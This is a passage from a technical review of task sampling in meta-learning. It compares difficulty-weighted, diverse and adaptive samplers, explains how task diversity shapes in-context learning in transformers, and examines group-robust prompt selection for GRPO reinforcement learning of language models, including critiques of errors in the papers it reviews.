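The method also did poorly on sine curves. It raised MAML's mean squared error from 0.94 to 1.17 with five support points, and from 0.50 to 0.79 with ten. DR-MAML had lowered the average error on sine curves, but its test set had many more tall curves than its training set. Without such a shift, training on hard curves has no comparable advantage in average error.

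In the same experiment, Kumar and colleagues report that MAML had an error of only 0.79 after training on a single repeated task, lower than with ordinary sampling. This is difficult to believe, because a network trained on only one sine curve can memorise it without using the support points, which should make it very bad at other curves. The sampler may not have repeated a single curve as intended.

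Diverse sampling matched class-uniform sampling on tieredImageNet but did slightly worse on the other two datasets. The biggest reported gain, on Omniglot tasks with 20 characters, is probably a mistake. Diverse sampling with the current network appears to raise the accuracy of matching networks from 74.6% to 85.4%, but the printed result, 85.36 ± 0.30, is identical to MAML's with the same sampler, and no other sampler brought matching networks above 75%.

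Kumar and colleagues suggest that task diversity can hurt performance through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a straight line fitted to two distant clusters of points may run from one cluster to the other instead of following the trend within each. They illustrate this with simple regression but do not show that it happens in their meta-learners.

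### Making every level of difficulty equally common

Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, tested a sampler that makes easy, medium and hard tasks equally common, rather than emphasising hard tasks or ignoring difficulty. They call it "uniform", but that is also the usual name for class-uniform sampling, so "difficulty-uniform" is clearer.

They define a task's difficulty as its query loss after adaptation. Nobody can draw tasks directly by difficulty without first running the learner on them, so Arnold and colleagues draw tasks in the ordinary way and change how much each one counts. If q is the density of a given difficulty under ordinary sampling and p is the density they want, a task's importance weight is

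w = p / q

For instance, a level of difficulty that should be twice as common gets a weight of 2.

The method calculates q by assuming that difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One version estimates μ and σ from 1,000 tasks with a pretrained network, and another, which takes less compute, updates them during training. The assumption is only approximate. In samples of 50 tasks, a standard test rejected it 14% of the time on mini-ImageNet and 17% on tieredImageNet, compared with 5% for truly normal data.

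Difficulty-uniform sampling spreads the weight evenly between μ − 2.58σ and μ + 2.58σ, a range that includes 99% of a normal distribution. If z is the number of standard deviations between a task's difficulty and the mean, the weight is

w = 1 / (5.16 φ(z))

where φ is the standard normal density. A task of average difficulty has a weight of 0.49. At two standard deviations from the mean the weight is 3.6, and at the edge of the range it is 13.5. The easiest tasks gain as much weight as the hardest. About 2% of tasks are more than two standard deviations harder than average, and they receive 11% of the total weight.

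The study also tested three other targets. The "hard" target spreads all the weight over the harder half of the range, and the "easy" target spreads it over the easier half. The curriculum target follows a bell curve whose centre moves from the easy end to the hard end during training. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to class-uniform sampling, averaged over four learners and three combinations of dataset and network.

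| Target | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hard | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| Curriculum | about 0 | +1.9 |
| Difficulty-uniform | +0.5 | +3.3 |

Difficulty-uniform sampling had the best accuracy, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Class-uniform sampling did so in 10, the curriculum in 9, and the easy and hard targets in 4 each. The largest gain was 8.7 points, for a prototypical network with five examples per class. For MAML on tieredImageNet, however, all the alternatives did worse than class-uniform sampling.

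The number of examples probably has such a strong effect because luck matters more when each class has only one. A task can have a high loss because its one image of a dog shows mostly grass. A sampler that favours high losses then selects unlucky draws, as CVaR-ML did with unlucky episodes. Arnold and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and found that the weighted losses within a batch varied about 1.9 times as much with one example per class as with five.

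Another difference between the targets has nothing to do with difficulty. Unequal weights make a batch less informative, which one can express as an effective number of equally weighted tasks:

(Σw)² / Σw²

In large batches drawn from a normal distribution, this comes to about 39% of the tasks for difficulty-uniform sampling but 20% for the hard and easy targets. The hard target may therefore have done worse partly because its updates were noisier. The hard target is also much more extreme than the tail objectives described earlier. Training on the worst 50% of tasks at most doubles a task's weight, while the hard target multiplies the weight of the hardest tasks by 27.

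Arnold and colleagues divide each batch's weighted loss by its effective number of tasks. They say this keeps heavily weighted batches from dominating, but the formula does the opposite. If fifteen tasks have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 13.5, the effective number is 2.4, and dividing by 2.4 instead of 16 makes the batch's loss almost seven times as large. They still report that this step prevented instability, perhaps because Adam rescales the updates.

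The study also gives some support to methods that predict difficulty. Tasks that were hard for one learning algorithm tended to be hard for the others, with rank correlations above 0.65. The 50 hardest of 1,000 tasks also remained harder on average than the 50 easiest throughout training. Difficulty therefore seems to depend largely on the task, at least for the hardest and easiest tasks, but this pattern is much weaker than the fixed ranking that the MPTS theorem requires.

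### Hard tasks and mislabelled tasks need different treatment

A fixed preference for any level of difficulty can fail when some of the data are wrong. In *Meta-learning with an Adaptive Task Scheduler*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, the scheduler, to choose tasks based on each candidate's query loss after adaptation and how well the gradients on its support and query sets agree.

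The agreement between gradients helps because it shows whether adaptation is useful. For a small step of size η,

L(θ′; Q) ≈ L(θ; Q) − η ∇L(θ; S) · ∇L(θ; Q)

The dot product of the support and query gradients is large when learning from the support set also lowers the loss on the query set. If the support gradient is (1, 2) and the query gradient is (2, 1), the product is 4 and adaptation lowers the query loss. If wrong labels change the support gradient to (−2, 1), the product is −3 and adaptation raises the query loss. A learnable hard task and a mislabelled task can therefore both have a high loss, but the gradients agree well only in the learnable task.

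The scheduler selects a batch from a pool of candidate tasks, and the learner takes a trial step on that batch. The learner's resulting accuracy on separate validation tasks is the reward used to update the scheduler. The updated scheduler then selects another batch for the learner's actual update.

Yao and colleagues tested the method in two difficult situations on mini-ImageNet. In one, 60% of the training tasks had corrupted support labels. In the other, only 16 of the 64 training classes were available. The table gives percentage accuracy with one and five examples per class. Focal loss is a standard method that gives more weight to high-loss items.

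| Training data | Class-uniform | Focal loss | Adaptive scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted labels | 41.7 / 55.8 | 41.9 / 53.6 | 44.2 / 59.5 |
| Few classes | 33.6 / 46.0 | 33.1 / 46.1 | 35.2 / 47.8 |

The scheduler learned to favour tasks with low losses when labels were corrupted, and tasks with high losses when labels were clean but there were few classes. Whether to prefer harder tasks therefore depends on why their losses are high. Using both the loss and the gradients also helped. With corrupted labels and one example per class, the scheduler reached 42.5% accuracy using only the loss and 42.3% using only the gradients.

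In a second application, the learner predicted how strongly chemical compounds act on proteins, with each protein as a separate task. A common standard for a useful prediction is a squared correlation above 0.3 with the measured values. On the full dataset, the scheduler increased the number of proteins whose predictions met this standard from 33 to 36 out of 100. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the scheduler increased the number from 21 to 31.

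These benefits require more computation, because the learner has to adapt to every candidate task before the scheduler can choose. The scheduler also needs reliable validation tasks. If these are mislabelled too, or differ from the tasks the learner will later face, the scheduler will be rewarded for choosing the wrong training tasks.

### Testing on new kinds of images

All the classes in mini-ImageNet come from the same collection of photographs, so images from another source provide a stricter test. Arnold and colleagues took learners trained on mini-ImageNet and tested them on birds, textures, aircraft and flowers. Difficulty-uniform sampling did better than class-uniform sampling in 49 of 64 comparisons, about equally well in 12 and worse in 3.

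One prototypical network improved from 37.5% to 41.6% on birds with one example per class, while another fell from 57.7% to 55.9% on flowers. The 64 comparisons are not independent, because they come from 16 pairs of trained learners, each tested on four collections. Even so, the gains were more consistent than on mini-ImageNet and tieredImageNet, where the less compute-intensive version used here beat or matched class-uniform sampling in 21 of 24 comparisons but often only matched it.

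Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, repeated most of Kumar and colleagues' comparisons with more learners. They too trained on mini-ImageNet, but they also tested the learners on two new kinds of images, birds and photographs of places. The table shows the average change in accuracy, relative to class-uniform sampling, for the six learners included in the ordinary test and both new ones.

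| Sampler | mini-ImageNet | Birds | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single batch | −2.7 | −3.5 | −5.6 |
| One new task per batch, copied | −1.3 | −1.5 | −5.0 |
| Hard-task mining | −3.4 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Diverse, fixed network | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Diverse, current network | −2.0 | −1.1 | −2.4 |

Class-uniform sampling was best on average in all three tests. The repetitive samplers lost more on places than on mini-ImageNet, while hard-task mining lost less on the new images. Hard and diverse tasks therefore seem to prepare a learner for unfamiliar images better than repetition does, but not better than ordinary sampling.

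Some learners were exceptions. On birds, filling each batch with copies of one new task raised MAML's accuracy from 33.6% to 34.0% and Reptile's from 36.6% to 38.0%. On tieredImageNet, diverse sampling with a fixed network raised accuracy by 1.2 points for matching networks but lowered it by 4.5 points for CNAPs. Wang, Qiang and colleagues conclude that no sampler is best for every learner and dataset.

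Some of these differences are too small to trust. In one of their tables, hard-task mining raises the accuracy of prototypical networks on mini-ImageNet from 47.3% to 47.9%, but in another it lowers accuracy from 49.3% to 47.2%. A conclusion that depends on one or two percentage points for a single learner could therefore change in another run.

ASr learns to weight tasks by how diverse their contents are, how compact and separate their classes are, and how much their support and query gradients differ. In its developers' tests, it raised accuracy on mini-ImageNet by an average of 2.0 points across 11 learners and beat class-uniform sampling in almost every test on new images.

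It is not clear why the sampler works. As printed, its objective is to lower the weighted training loss while the learner stays fixed, and the easiest way to do that is to put all the weight on the task with the lowest loss. Yao and colleagues' scheduler avoids this because its reward comes from separate validation tasks.

### Why the findings seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "diversity", which can refer to differences between the classes in one task, between the tasks in one batch, or between all the tasks in a training run. A sampler can have high diversity in one sense and low diversity in another. If it fills each batch with copies of one new task, there is no variety within a batch, but the learner still sees thousands of tasks over thousands of batches. A sampler that always combines very different classes, such as dogs, ships and mushrooms, has high diversity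 within each task but gives the learner little practice in telling similar kinds of dog apart.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that, for learners that compare images by distance, hard tasks are less diverse because they contain similar classes. Yet with one such learner, hard-task mining had a diversity score of 1.69, higher than class-uniform sampling. Both can be true if the classes within each task are similar but the tasks differ from one another.

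Researchers also define "difficulty" differently. Arnold and colleagues measure it by the query loss, while Wang, Qiang and colleagues measure it by the disagreement between support and query gradients. A task with unusual but correctly labelled images could be hard by the first measure and easy by the second.

Most of the tests report average accuracy, which tail methods are not designed to improve. Suppose hard-task mining lowers accuracy from 60% to 57% on nine tasks out of ten and raises it from 30% to 45% on the tenth. The average falls from 57% to 55.8%, even though accuracy on the hardest task has improved. So the studies show that hard-task mining often lowers average accuracy somewhat, but they don't show whether it helps the worst tasks. MPTS later improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst tasks with CLIP, but CLIP had already been trained on a huge number of images,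 whereas most of the learners in these older studies were small networks trained from scratch.

### Resemblance to the test tasks

A more recent study, *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (Myren, Parikh and Klein, 2026), suggests that diversity may be the wrong thing to measure. It compared samplers on earthquake recordings instead of images, using 243 tasks simulated by varying the earthquake's source and the ground's structure. In each task, the learner decides whether a five-second recording contains an earthquake signal or only noise.

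To measure how similar two tasks are, the researchers trained a separate network on each and compared the networks' internal representations of the data. Networks generally did better on each other's tasks when their representations were similar. The researchers then arranged all the tasks in a tree, with similar tasks on neighbouring branches, and set aside one large branch of 102 tasks for testing.

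They compared two samplers for training on the rest. One gave every task the same probability. The other gave every branch of the tree the same total probability, so that a large group of nearly identical tasks would not dominate. The second sampler is more diverse in the ordinary sense.

Diverse sampling made performance worse on the simulated test tasks but better on a second test set of real earthquakes. These results matched a shift in the training tasks, which became less similar to the simulated test tasks and more similar to the real earthquakes. Myren and colleagues conclude that diversity helps only when it brings training closer to the tasks the learner will face.

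This agrees with the bound by Fallah and colleagues, which also favours training tasks that resemble the new one. It could also explain why difficulty-uniform sampling did well on new kinds of images. If nobody knows whether the new tasks will be easy or hard, covering the whole range of difficulty makes it likely that some training tasks will be about as hard as the new ones. Arnold and colleagues give much the same reason for their method, and add that anyone who knows the test distribution should favour the tasks most likely under it.

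The evidence is still limited, since the comparison by Myren and colleagues covers two samplers, two test sets and two closely related learners, Reptile and a simplified version of MAML. Their similarity measure is also imperfect. By this measure, the real earthquakes were moderately similar to the simulated ones, but the learners adapted to them much more slowly than to the simulated test tasks. The measure also requires a network trained on labelled data from the test tasks, which users often do not have when they choose their training tasks.

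None of these studies varied the difficulty of the training tasks separately from their similarity to the test tasks. One could do so by dividing the training tasks into four groups (hard or easy, similar to the test tasks or not), training a separate learner mainly on each group, and measuring each learner's average accuracy and its accuracy on the hardest test tasks.

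## Task diversity and in-context learning in transformers

Several groups have trained transformers on small regression problems, where each task is just a short list of numbers. This lets them choose exactly which tasks occur in training and so control how closely those tasks resemble the test tasks, which is hard to do with photographs or earthquake recordings. They can also often calculate the best possible predictions.

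These transformers adapt by in-context learning. They take the support examples as part of their input and predict the output for a new input without changing their parameters. The transformer for system identification adapted this way, as does a language model whose prompt contains a few solved examples.

In the standard set-up, a task is a vector w, and its outputs are y = w · x plus noise. For example, w = (2, 3) gives y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise. The model receives some pairs of x and y, then predicts y for another x. Training minimises the expected risk, using squared error.

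### Known tasks and new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. They drew a fixed list of task vectors from an eight-dimensional normal distribution and trained the transformer only on that list, with up to 16 examples per task and noise variance σ² = 0.25. They then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution.

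They compared the model with two ideal predictors. If every task comes from the list, the best estimate of w is a Bayesian average of the listed vectors, in which task i has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so tasks that fit the examples well count for most. If w can be any draw from the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

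ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose w is a single number, the list contains only 1 and 3, and the new task is w = 1.8. After four examples with x = 1 that happen to have no noise, the Bayesian average gives 1.003 and ridge regression gives 1.69. More examples bring ridge regression closer to 1.8 and the Bayesian average closer to 1.

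With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian average and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it became more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data per task made the model more like the Bayesian average below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold roughly doubled when the dimension doubled, and it was lower for a smaller model, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

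The transformer solved new tasks only because it did not fully minimise its training loss, since the Bayesian average has a lower loss on the listed tasks. A tail or worst-case objective would not change this, because reweighting the list changes only the Bayesian average's starting weights. With enough examples, the average still converges to the listed task that fits best.

### Four tasks can be enough

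Training may not need many tasks if they are well chosen. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that a model learns its list of training tasks in stages. It first predicts with the average training task, then approximates ridge regression, and only later learns the details that distinguish the listed tasks from other possible ones.

The middle stage depends only on the mean and covariance of the list of task vectors. The later stages depend on how the list departs from a normal distribution, for example in its skewness or kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A large random sample departs very little, which leaves little to memorise. A small list can also have the right mean and covariance. For example, the four vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) average to zero and vary equally in every direction.

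Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features and trainable output weights on four tasks with these properties. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise the four tasks after a billion training samples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks, with the same dimension and noise as in the 2023 study. With ordinary kurtosis, the transformer approached ridge regression and later memorised the list. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% delayed memorisation, and with no kurtosis the transformer still solved new tasks at the end of training.

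The two studies disagree about why a model solves new tasks. Turnbull and Simon attribute it to underfitting, which enough training would undo. Raventós and colleagues doubted that underfitting was the whole explanation, because above the threshold even four times as much training did not move the model back towards memorising the list. Both results are possible if the model gains so little from memorising a long random list that it would need far more training to do so. With a short or lopsided list, stopping early can therefore matter as much as choosing the tasks.

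### How different the tasks have to be

A large set of training tasks may still contain only similar tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how widely they vary. Their task vectors all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Training tasks come from a cap of this sphere that contains every vector within an angle φ of a fixed centre, so φ = 90° gives half the sphere and φ = 180° gives all of it. Test tasks come from narrow bands at increasing distances from the centre, so many lie outside the support of the training distribution.

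With ten dimensions and 50 examples per task, transformers trained on narrow caps did well inside the cap and badly outside it. Once φ reached about 120°, the error was low everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere. The farthest test tasks were then about 60° from the nearest training task. At that angle, using one unit vector in place of another is no better than always predicting zero, so the model can't have been copying the nearest training task.

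The necessary breadth varied with the type of problem:

| Problem | Breadth at which the model generalised |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | 120° |
| Linear regression with noise | 135° |
| Classification into two classes | 135° |
| Small neural network, each layer drawn from its own cap | 135° |
| Small neural network, all parameters drawn from one cap | 60° |

For linear regression, the threshold did not change with the depth of the transformer or the dimension of the task. A 120° cap leaves out 25% of the sphere in three dimensions but only 6% in ten, so the share of possible tasks missing from training does not determine the threshold.

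Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks drawn from a cap of one of 12 widths. With too few tasks, the models only memorised. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They succeeded everywhere only with many tasks and a wide cap, and the width they needed depended on the number of tasks. With few tasks from a wide cap, they did poorly even inside the cap because the tasks were spread too thinly.

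Training on a wide cap also has a disadvantage. With few examples, models trained on caps of up to about 90° predicted tasks inside their cap better than ordinary least squares did, because they had learned roughly where w was. Models trained on wider caps performed only about as well as least squares. A narrow cap is therefore better for a user who has only a few examples of each task and is sure that future tasks will resemble the training tasks.

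### Combining directions from separate tasks

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how a model can succeed on tasks outside the training support. They divide the training tasks into groups, where the tasks in each group vary only along certain directions, and measure diversity by the number of directions the groups do not share.

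Suppose one group contains tasks of the form y = ax₁ and another contains tasks of the form y = bx₂. No training task uses both inputs, so y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ has a training probability of zero. Kwon and colleagues study a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which in effect calculates

c = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and then predicts xᵀAc

where n is the number of examples, x is the new input and A is a matrix fixed by training. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, c approaches w as n grows. For the new task, c therefore approaches (2, 3). The first group has taught the model to use the first component of c and the second group to use the second component, so the model predicts 2x₁ + 3x₂ correctly.

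If the inputs also include x₃, which did not affect the output in either group, training does not teach the model to use it. On the task y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃, the model still predicts 2x₁ + 3x₂, and its mean squared error is 4² = 16 however many examples it is given.

The theorems generalise both cases. For new tasks that combine directions from training, the error approaches the noise variance σ² as prompts become longer, even if such combinations had zero probability in training. If the directions of the new tasks are tilted by an angle θ away from all the training directions, the error approaches

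q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of training directions. Without noise, a tilt of 30° leaves 25% of the error of a model that always predicts zero, and a tilt of 45° leaves half.

These results assume infinitely long prompts. An earlier version of the analysis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), gives a condition for finite prompts. With two groups of five directions each and no noise, linear attention needs about 100 examples to reduce the error to 10% of the error from predicting zero, and about 1,090 to reduce it to 1%. Least squares would find the ten coefficients exactly from ten examples.

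Kwon and colleagues tested the same two groups with a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer in 20 dimensions. After being trained on the groups separately, the transformer reached nearly zero error on tasks that combined their directions. On tasks outside those directions, error remained even with longer prompts and grew with the angle, as the theorem predicts. Transformers trained on three cosine functions one at a time could also predict mixtures of all three, while those trained on only one could not. The same was true of three Hermite polynomials.

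Diversity can also speed up training. The model first learns the directions that occur in both groups, then quickly learns the others. In an approximate analysis, this shortens the slowest phase of training by at most 17% compared with drawing all tasks from one broad distribution, with the largest reduction when the groups share about a tenth of all the directions. If the groups share no directions, this phase is no shorter, but the model can still combine what it learned from the two groups.

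### What the span does not explain

This account suggests that training tasks should cover every ingredient of future tasks, but need not cover every combination. Giving hard tasks more weight cannot add an ingredient that is missing from training.

However, the theorems do not explain the 120° threshold. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that together span all ten dimensions, so by the same reasoning linear attention should eventually succeed everywhere. Linear attention also cannot reproduce the failure that Goddard and colleagues observed on the far side of the sphere, because reversing the sign of w reverses the sign of every output, and therefore of c and the prediction. A linear model that succeeds on w thus succeeds equally on −w, whereas their transformers trained on narrow caps learned to treat opposite tasks differently.

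The linear model also cannot show how much the number of tasks matters. Its squared error depends on the training tasks only through the average of wwᵀ, so with long prompts, training it on just the two tasks y = x₁ and y = x₂ would work as well as training it on thousands of tasks from the two groups. Covering every direction is necessary in these experiments, but it may not be enough for a full transformer. Unlike the linear model, a full transformer can memorise a list of tasks, so it may also need more tasks, a more balanced selection or early stopping.

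In real problems, the full list of directions is rarely known, and other kinds of change can still cause failure. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers on noiseless polynomials, with enough examples to determine each one exactly. The models were nearly perfect on the training distribution but much worse when either the inputs or the polynomials shifted. They attribute this partly to the architecture, because the final normalisation limits the size of the outputs and attention concentrates on a few examples. Choosing better training tasks may not overcome such limits.

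### Preparing for distant tasks

Tasks far from the centre of the training distribution can be inside its support but so rare that the model barely prepares for them. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound how far an ideal Bayesian learner remains from identifying a task w after T examples. The main term is proportional to

ln(1/π(w)) / T

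where π(w) is the density of the training distribution at w. The next table gives ln(1/π(w)) for a one-dimensional normal distribution and for a heavy-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), both scaled to a variance of 1.

| Distance of the task from the centre | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The heavy-tailed distribution raises error slightly on common tasks and lowers it a great deal on distant ones. Transformers trained on linear regression showed the same trade-off. The normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts in the test tasks, and heavy-tailed distributions did better for large shifts. These results came from training on a new task at every step. With a small fixed set of tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage because a few extreme tasks represent the rest poorly.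 Preparing for distant tasks therefore requires more training tasks and some loss of average performance.

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) concludes that the best training tasks for a model that can reason for longer at test time are hard as well as diverse and relevant. Its theory covers only linear regression with a single layer of linear attention, but experiments with GPT-2 supported it.

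### Guarantees for the worst case

None of these transformers was trained with a worst-case or tail objective. Goddard and colleagues came closest to measuring worst-case error by testing on the band of tasks farthest from the training cap, but they averaged the error over that band.

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves a guarantee for the worst test distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. Its training tasks are random functions of varying smoothness, and smoother functions are easier to learn. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the factor by which the test distribution multiplies each task's probability. Testing only on the worst fraction ρ of tasks gives a divergence of 1/ρ − 1, which is 2.3 for the worst 30% and 99 for the worst 1%.

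For each level of smoothness, a large enough transformer trained on enough tasks improves at the best possible rate as the number of examples grows, under every test distribution within the chosen distance. Training on the average loss is sufficient. This suggests that the conflict between average and tail performance comes partly from limited models and data, since a transformer that can recognise the type of task from its examples need not use one compromise for all tasks.

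The theorem does not specify how large the model must be or how many tasks it needs, and both grow with the distance. Training controls the gap between the transformer and the ideal predictor only on average. For the worst fraction ρ of tasks, this gap's contribution to the bound is proportional to 1/√ρ, so it is 1.8 times as large for the worst 30% as for all tasks, and ten times as large for the worst 1%. The bound is therefore not useful for a single task with zero probability. Ma and colleagues state that their risk is an average over the test distribution, not a maximum over tasks, and that further training may help if the support changes. In their simulations, shifts in the distribution barely raised the average error.

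*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) allows the test distribution to move outside the training support. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the tasks move, and concludes that the largest tolerable shift grows with the square root of attention-head size. Synthetic tests gave an exponent of 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. But the proof assumes that one layer of linear attention performs exact ridge regression, which is impossible because ridge regression needs a different matrix inverse for each prompt and the layer's weights are fixed. If the assumption were true, models would make the same predictions whatever their head size, so head size could not affect robustness.

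Some worst-case errors are unavoidable for any in-context learner. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (2026) constructs pairs of tasks that agree on all N examples the learner is given but differ by 1 at another point. The learner must make the same prediction for both tasks, so its error at that point is at least 0.5 on one of them. No choice of training tasks can prevent this, but a learner that selects its own examples may be able to distinguish the two tasks.

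## Choosing prompts by difficulty in language-model training

Developers who train language models to reason must also choose which tasks to train on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a prompt such as a mathematics problem, writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if a program finds the answer correct. Each prompt can be treated as a task whose risk is the model's failure rate. This extends the idea of task sampling, but it is not strictly meta-learning, because the model usually answers every prompt with the same parameters, without a support set or a separate adaptation step.

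The choice of prompts matters because each answer can run to thousands of words. But always choosing the hardest prompts would fail, because under a widely used training algorithm the model learns nothing from a prompt it never solves.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It generates several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An answer with reward r has the advantage

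A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. With four answers, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
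|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none wrong |

If the four answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt has no effect on training. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

For a prompt with success rate p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, falls to 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and is zero when p is 0% or 100%. The chance that four answers to the prompt include both right and wrong ones is 88% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 10%, and 4% when p is 1%.

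GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of a rare correct answer, but with four answers per prompt this hardly changes how the average gradient varies with the success rate. In a simple model where one parameter sets the log-odds of success, the average gradient for that parameter at a 10% success rate is 38% of its size at a 50% success rate, compared with 36% without the division.

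### Groups that change as the model improves

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with group DRO. The method sorts prompts into ten groups by pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct, with each group spanning 0.1. It estimates pass@8 by checking whether any of eight answers is correct each time a prompt comes up and averaging the results over recent visits. A prompt changes group only when its average crosses a boundary by some margin, which keeps prompts from switching back and forth.

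Group 0 is defined as having the lowest pass@8, so it contains the hardest prompts. Two captions in the paper contradict this. One describes group 0 as solved, and the other calls the highest groups the hardest.

The groups distinguish between hard prompts much more finely than between easy ones. A model that solves a prompt with probability p on each attempt has a pass@8 of 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is already 90% when p is 25%. The top group therefore includes every prompt with a success rate above 25%, from those of medium difficulty to those the model always solves. Groups 6 to 8 cover success rates of about 11% to 25%.

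The sorting is also slow because, with 14,100 training prompts and 256 per batch, each prompt comes up about once every 55 updates. After one visit, a prompt's average is either 0 or 1, which puts it in the bottom or top group. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be noisy early in training.

### An adversary that reweights the groups

Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, gives each group a weight and multiplies the advantages of its answers by that weight. It does not change which prompts enter the batch. The weight grows exponentially with the group's score S, a running average of its recent losses:

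weight = exp(0.65 S), up to a maximum of 15

A group whose score is higher by 1 therefore counts 1.9 times as much.

The loss behind this score is not the failure rate. It is the loss that GRPO itself minimises, which, leaving aside a limit on large changes, is

−(average of A × ratio) + 0.001 × KL

The ratio measures how much more or less likely each part of an answer has become since the model generated it, and KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Before the model updates on a batch, every ratio is 1. Because the advantages for each prompt sum to zero, the first term is then zero however hard the prompt is. That leaves only the small KL penalty and any changes that arise while the model trains on the batch, so a prompt the model never solves can have the same loss as one it always solves.

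The adversary may respond partly to how rare a group is. In their experiments, Panaganti and colleagues divide each group's loss by the group's share of the batch to keep common groups from dominating. But the loss is already an average, so group size does not inflate it. If two groups make up 2% and 40% of the batch and have the same positive average loss, the division makes the rare group's loss 20 times the common group's.

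The highest weights went to groups 6 to 8 late in training, not to group 0. Even the maximum weight of 15 would have no effect on a prompt that the model never solves, because it would multiply a training signal of zero. The method therefore mostly emphasises prompts that are difficult but solvable, which gives some protection against the impossible tasks that can dominate TR-MAML.

Regrouping the prompts also changes what worst-group performance means. In ordinary group DRO, the groups are fixed, so a lower loss on the worst group means the learner has improved on it. Here, prompts leave group 0 when the model improves on them, so the group's pass@8 stays below roughly 10% until the group is empty, no matter how much the model learns.

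The theory behind the weights assumes that the groups are fixed. It shows that exponential weights minimise a smooth approximation of the worst group's loss. The approximation exceeds that loss by at most ln(B)/η, where B is the number of groups and η is the rate in the exponent. With ten groups and η = 0.65, this bound is about 3.5, which would be of little use for losses between 0 and 1. The convergence theorem assumes convex losses, so Panaganti and colleagues present it only as an idealisation.

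### More answers where the signal is noisy

The second method, Rollout-GDRO, gives every prompt the same weight but varies how many answers the model generates. Each group gets between 2 and 12 answers per prompt, with an average of 4 over the batch. The paper calls this controller an adversary too, but it is meant to help the learner by reducing noise in the gradient.

Suppose group b makes up a share q_b of the batch and its gradient has variance v_b with one answer per prompt. With n_b answers, the total noise is roughly

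Σ q_b v_b / n_b

For a fixed average number of answers, the noise is lowest when n_b, the number of answers for group b, is proportional to the square root of the group's variance, v_b. If two equally large groups have variances of 1 and 9, the best split is 2 and 6 answers, respectively. The noise is then 1.0, compared with 1.25 if both groups get 4.

The controller learns from the same GRPO loss as the first method instead of using this rule directly. Each answer adds a penalty, which rises when the average number of answers per prompt exceeds four. Based on the training logs, its allocation still reduced the standard error by an estimated 23% to 37% compared with four answers for every prompt.

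The paper reports that, with this method, groups 5 and above receive over 80% of the answers while containing less than 20% of the prompts, which cannot be right as described. If the other 80% of prompts get the minimum of two answers each, the rest can get at most 60% of the total. The 80% figure probably comes from comparing answers per prompt between groups without accounting for group size.

Sampling more answers to a very hard prompt can help, whereas giving the prompt more weight does not. At a success rate of 1%, increasing the number of answers from four to twelve raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 4% to 11%.

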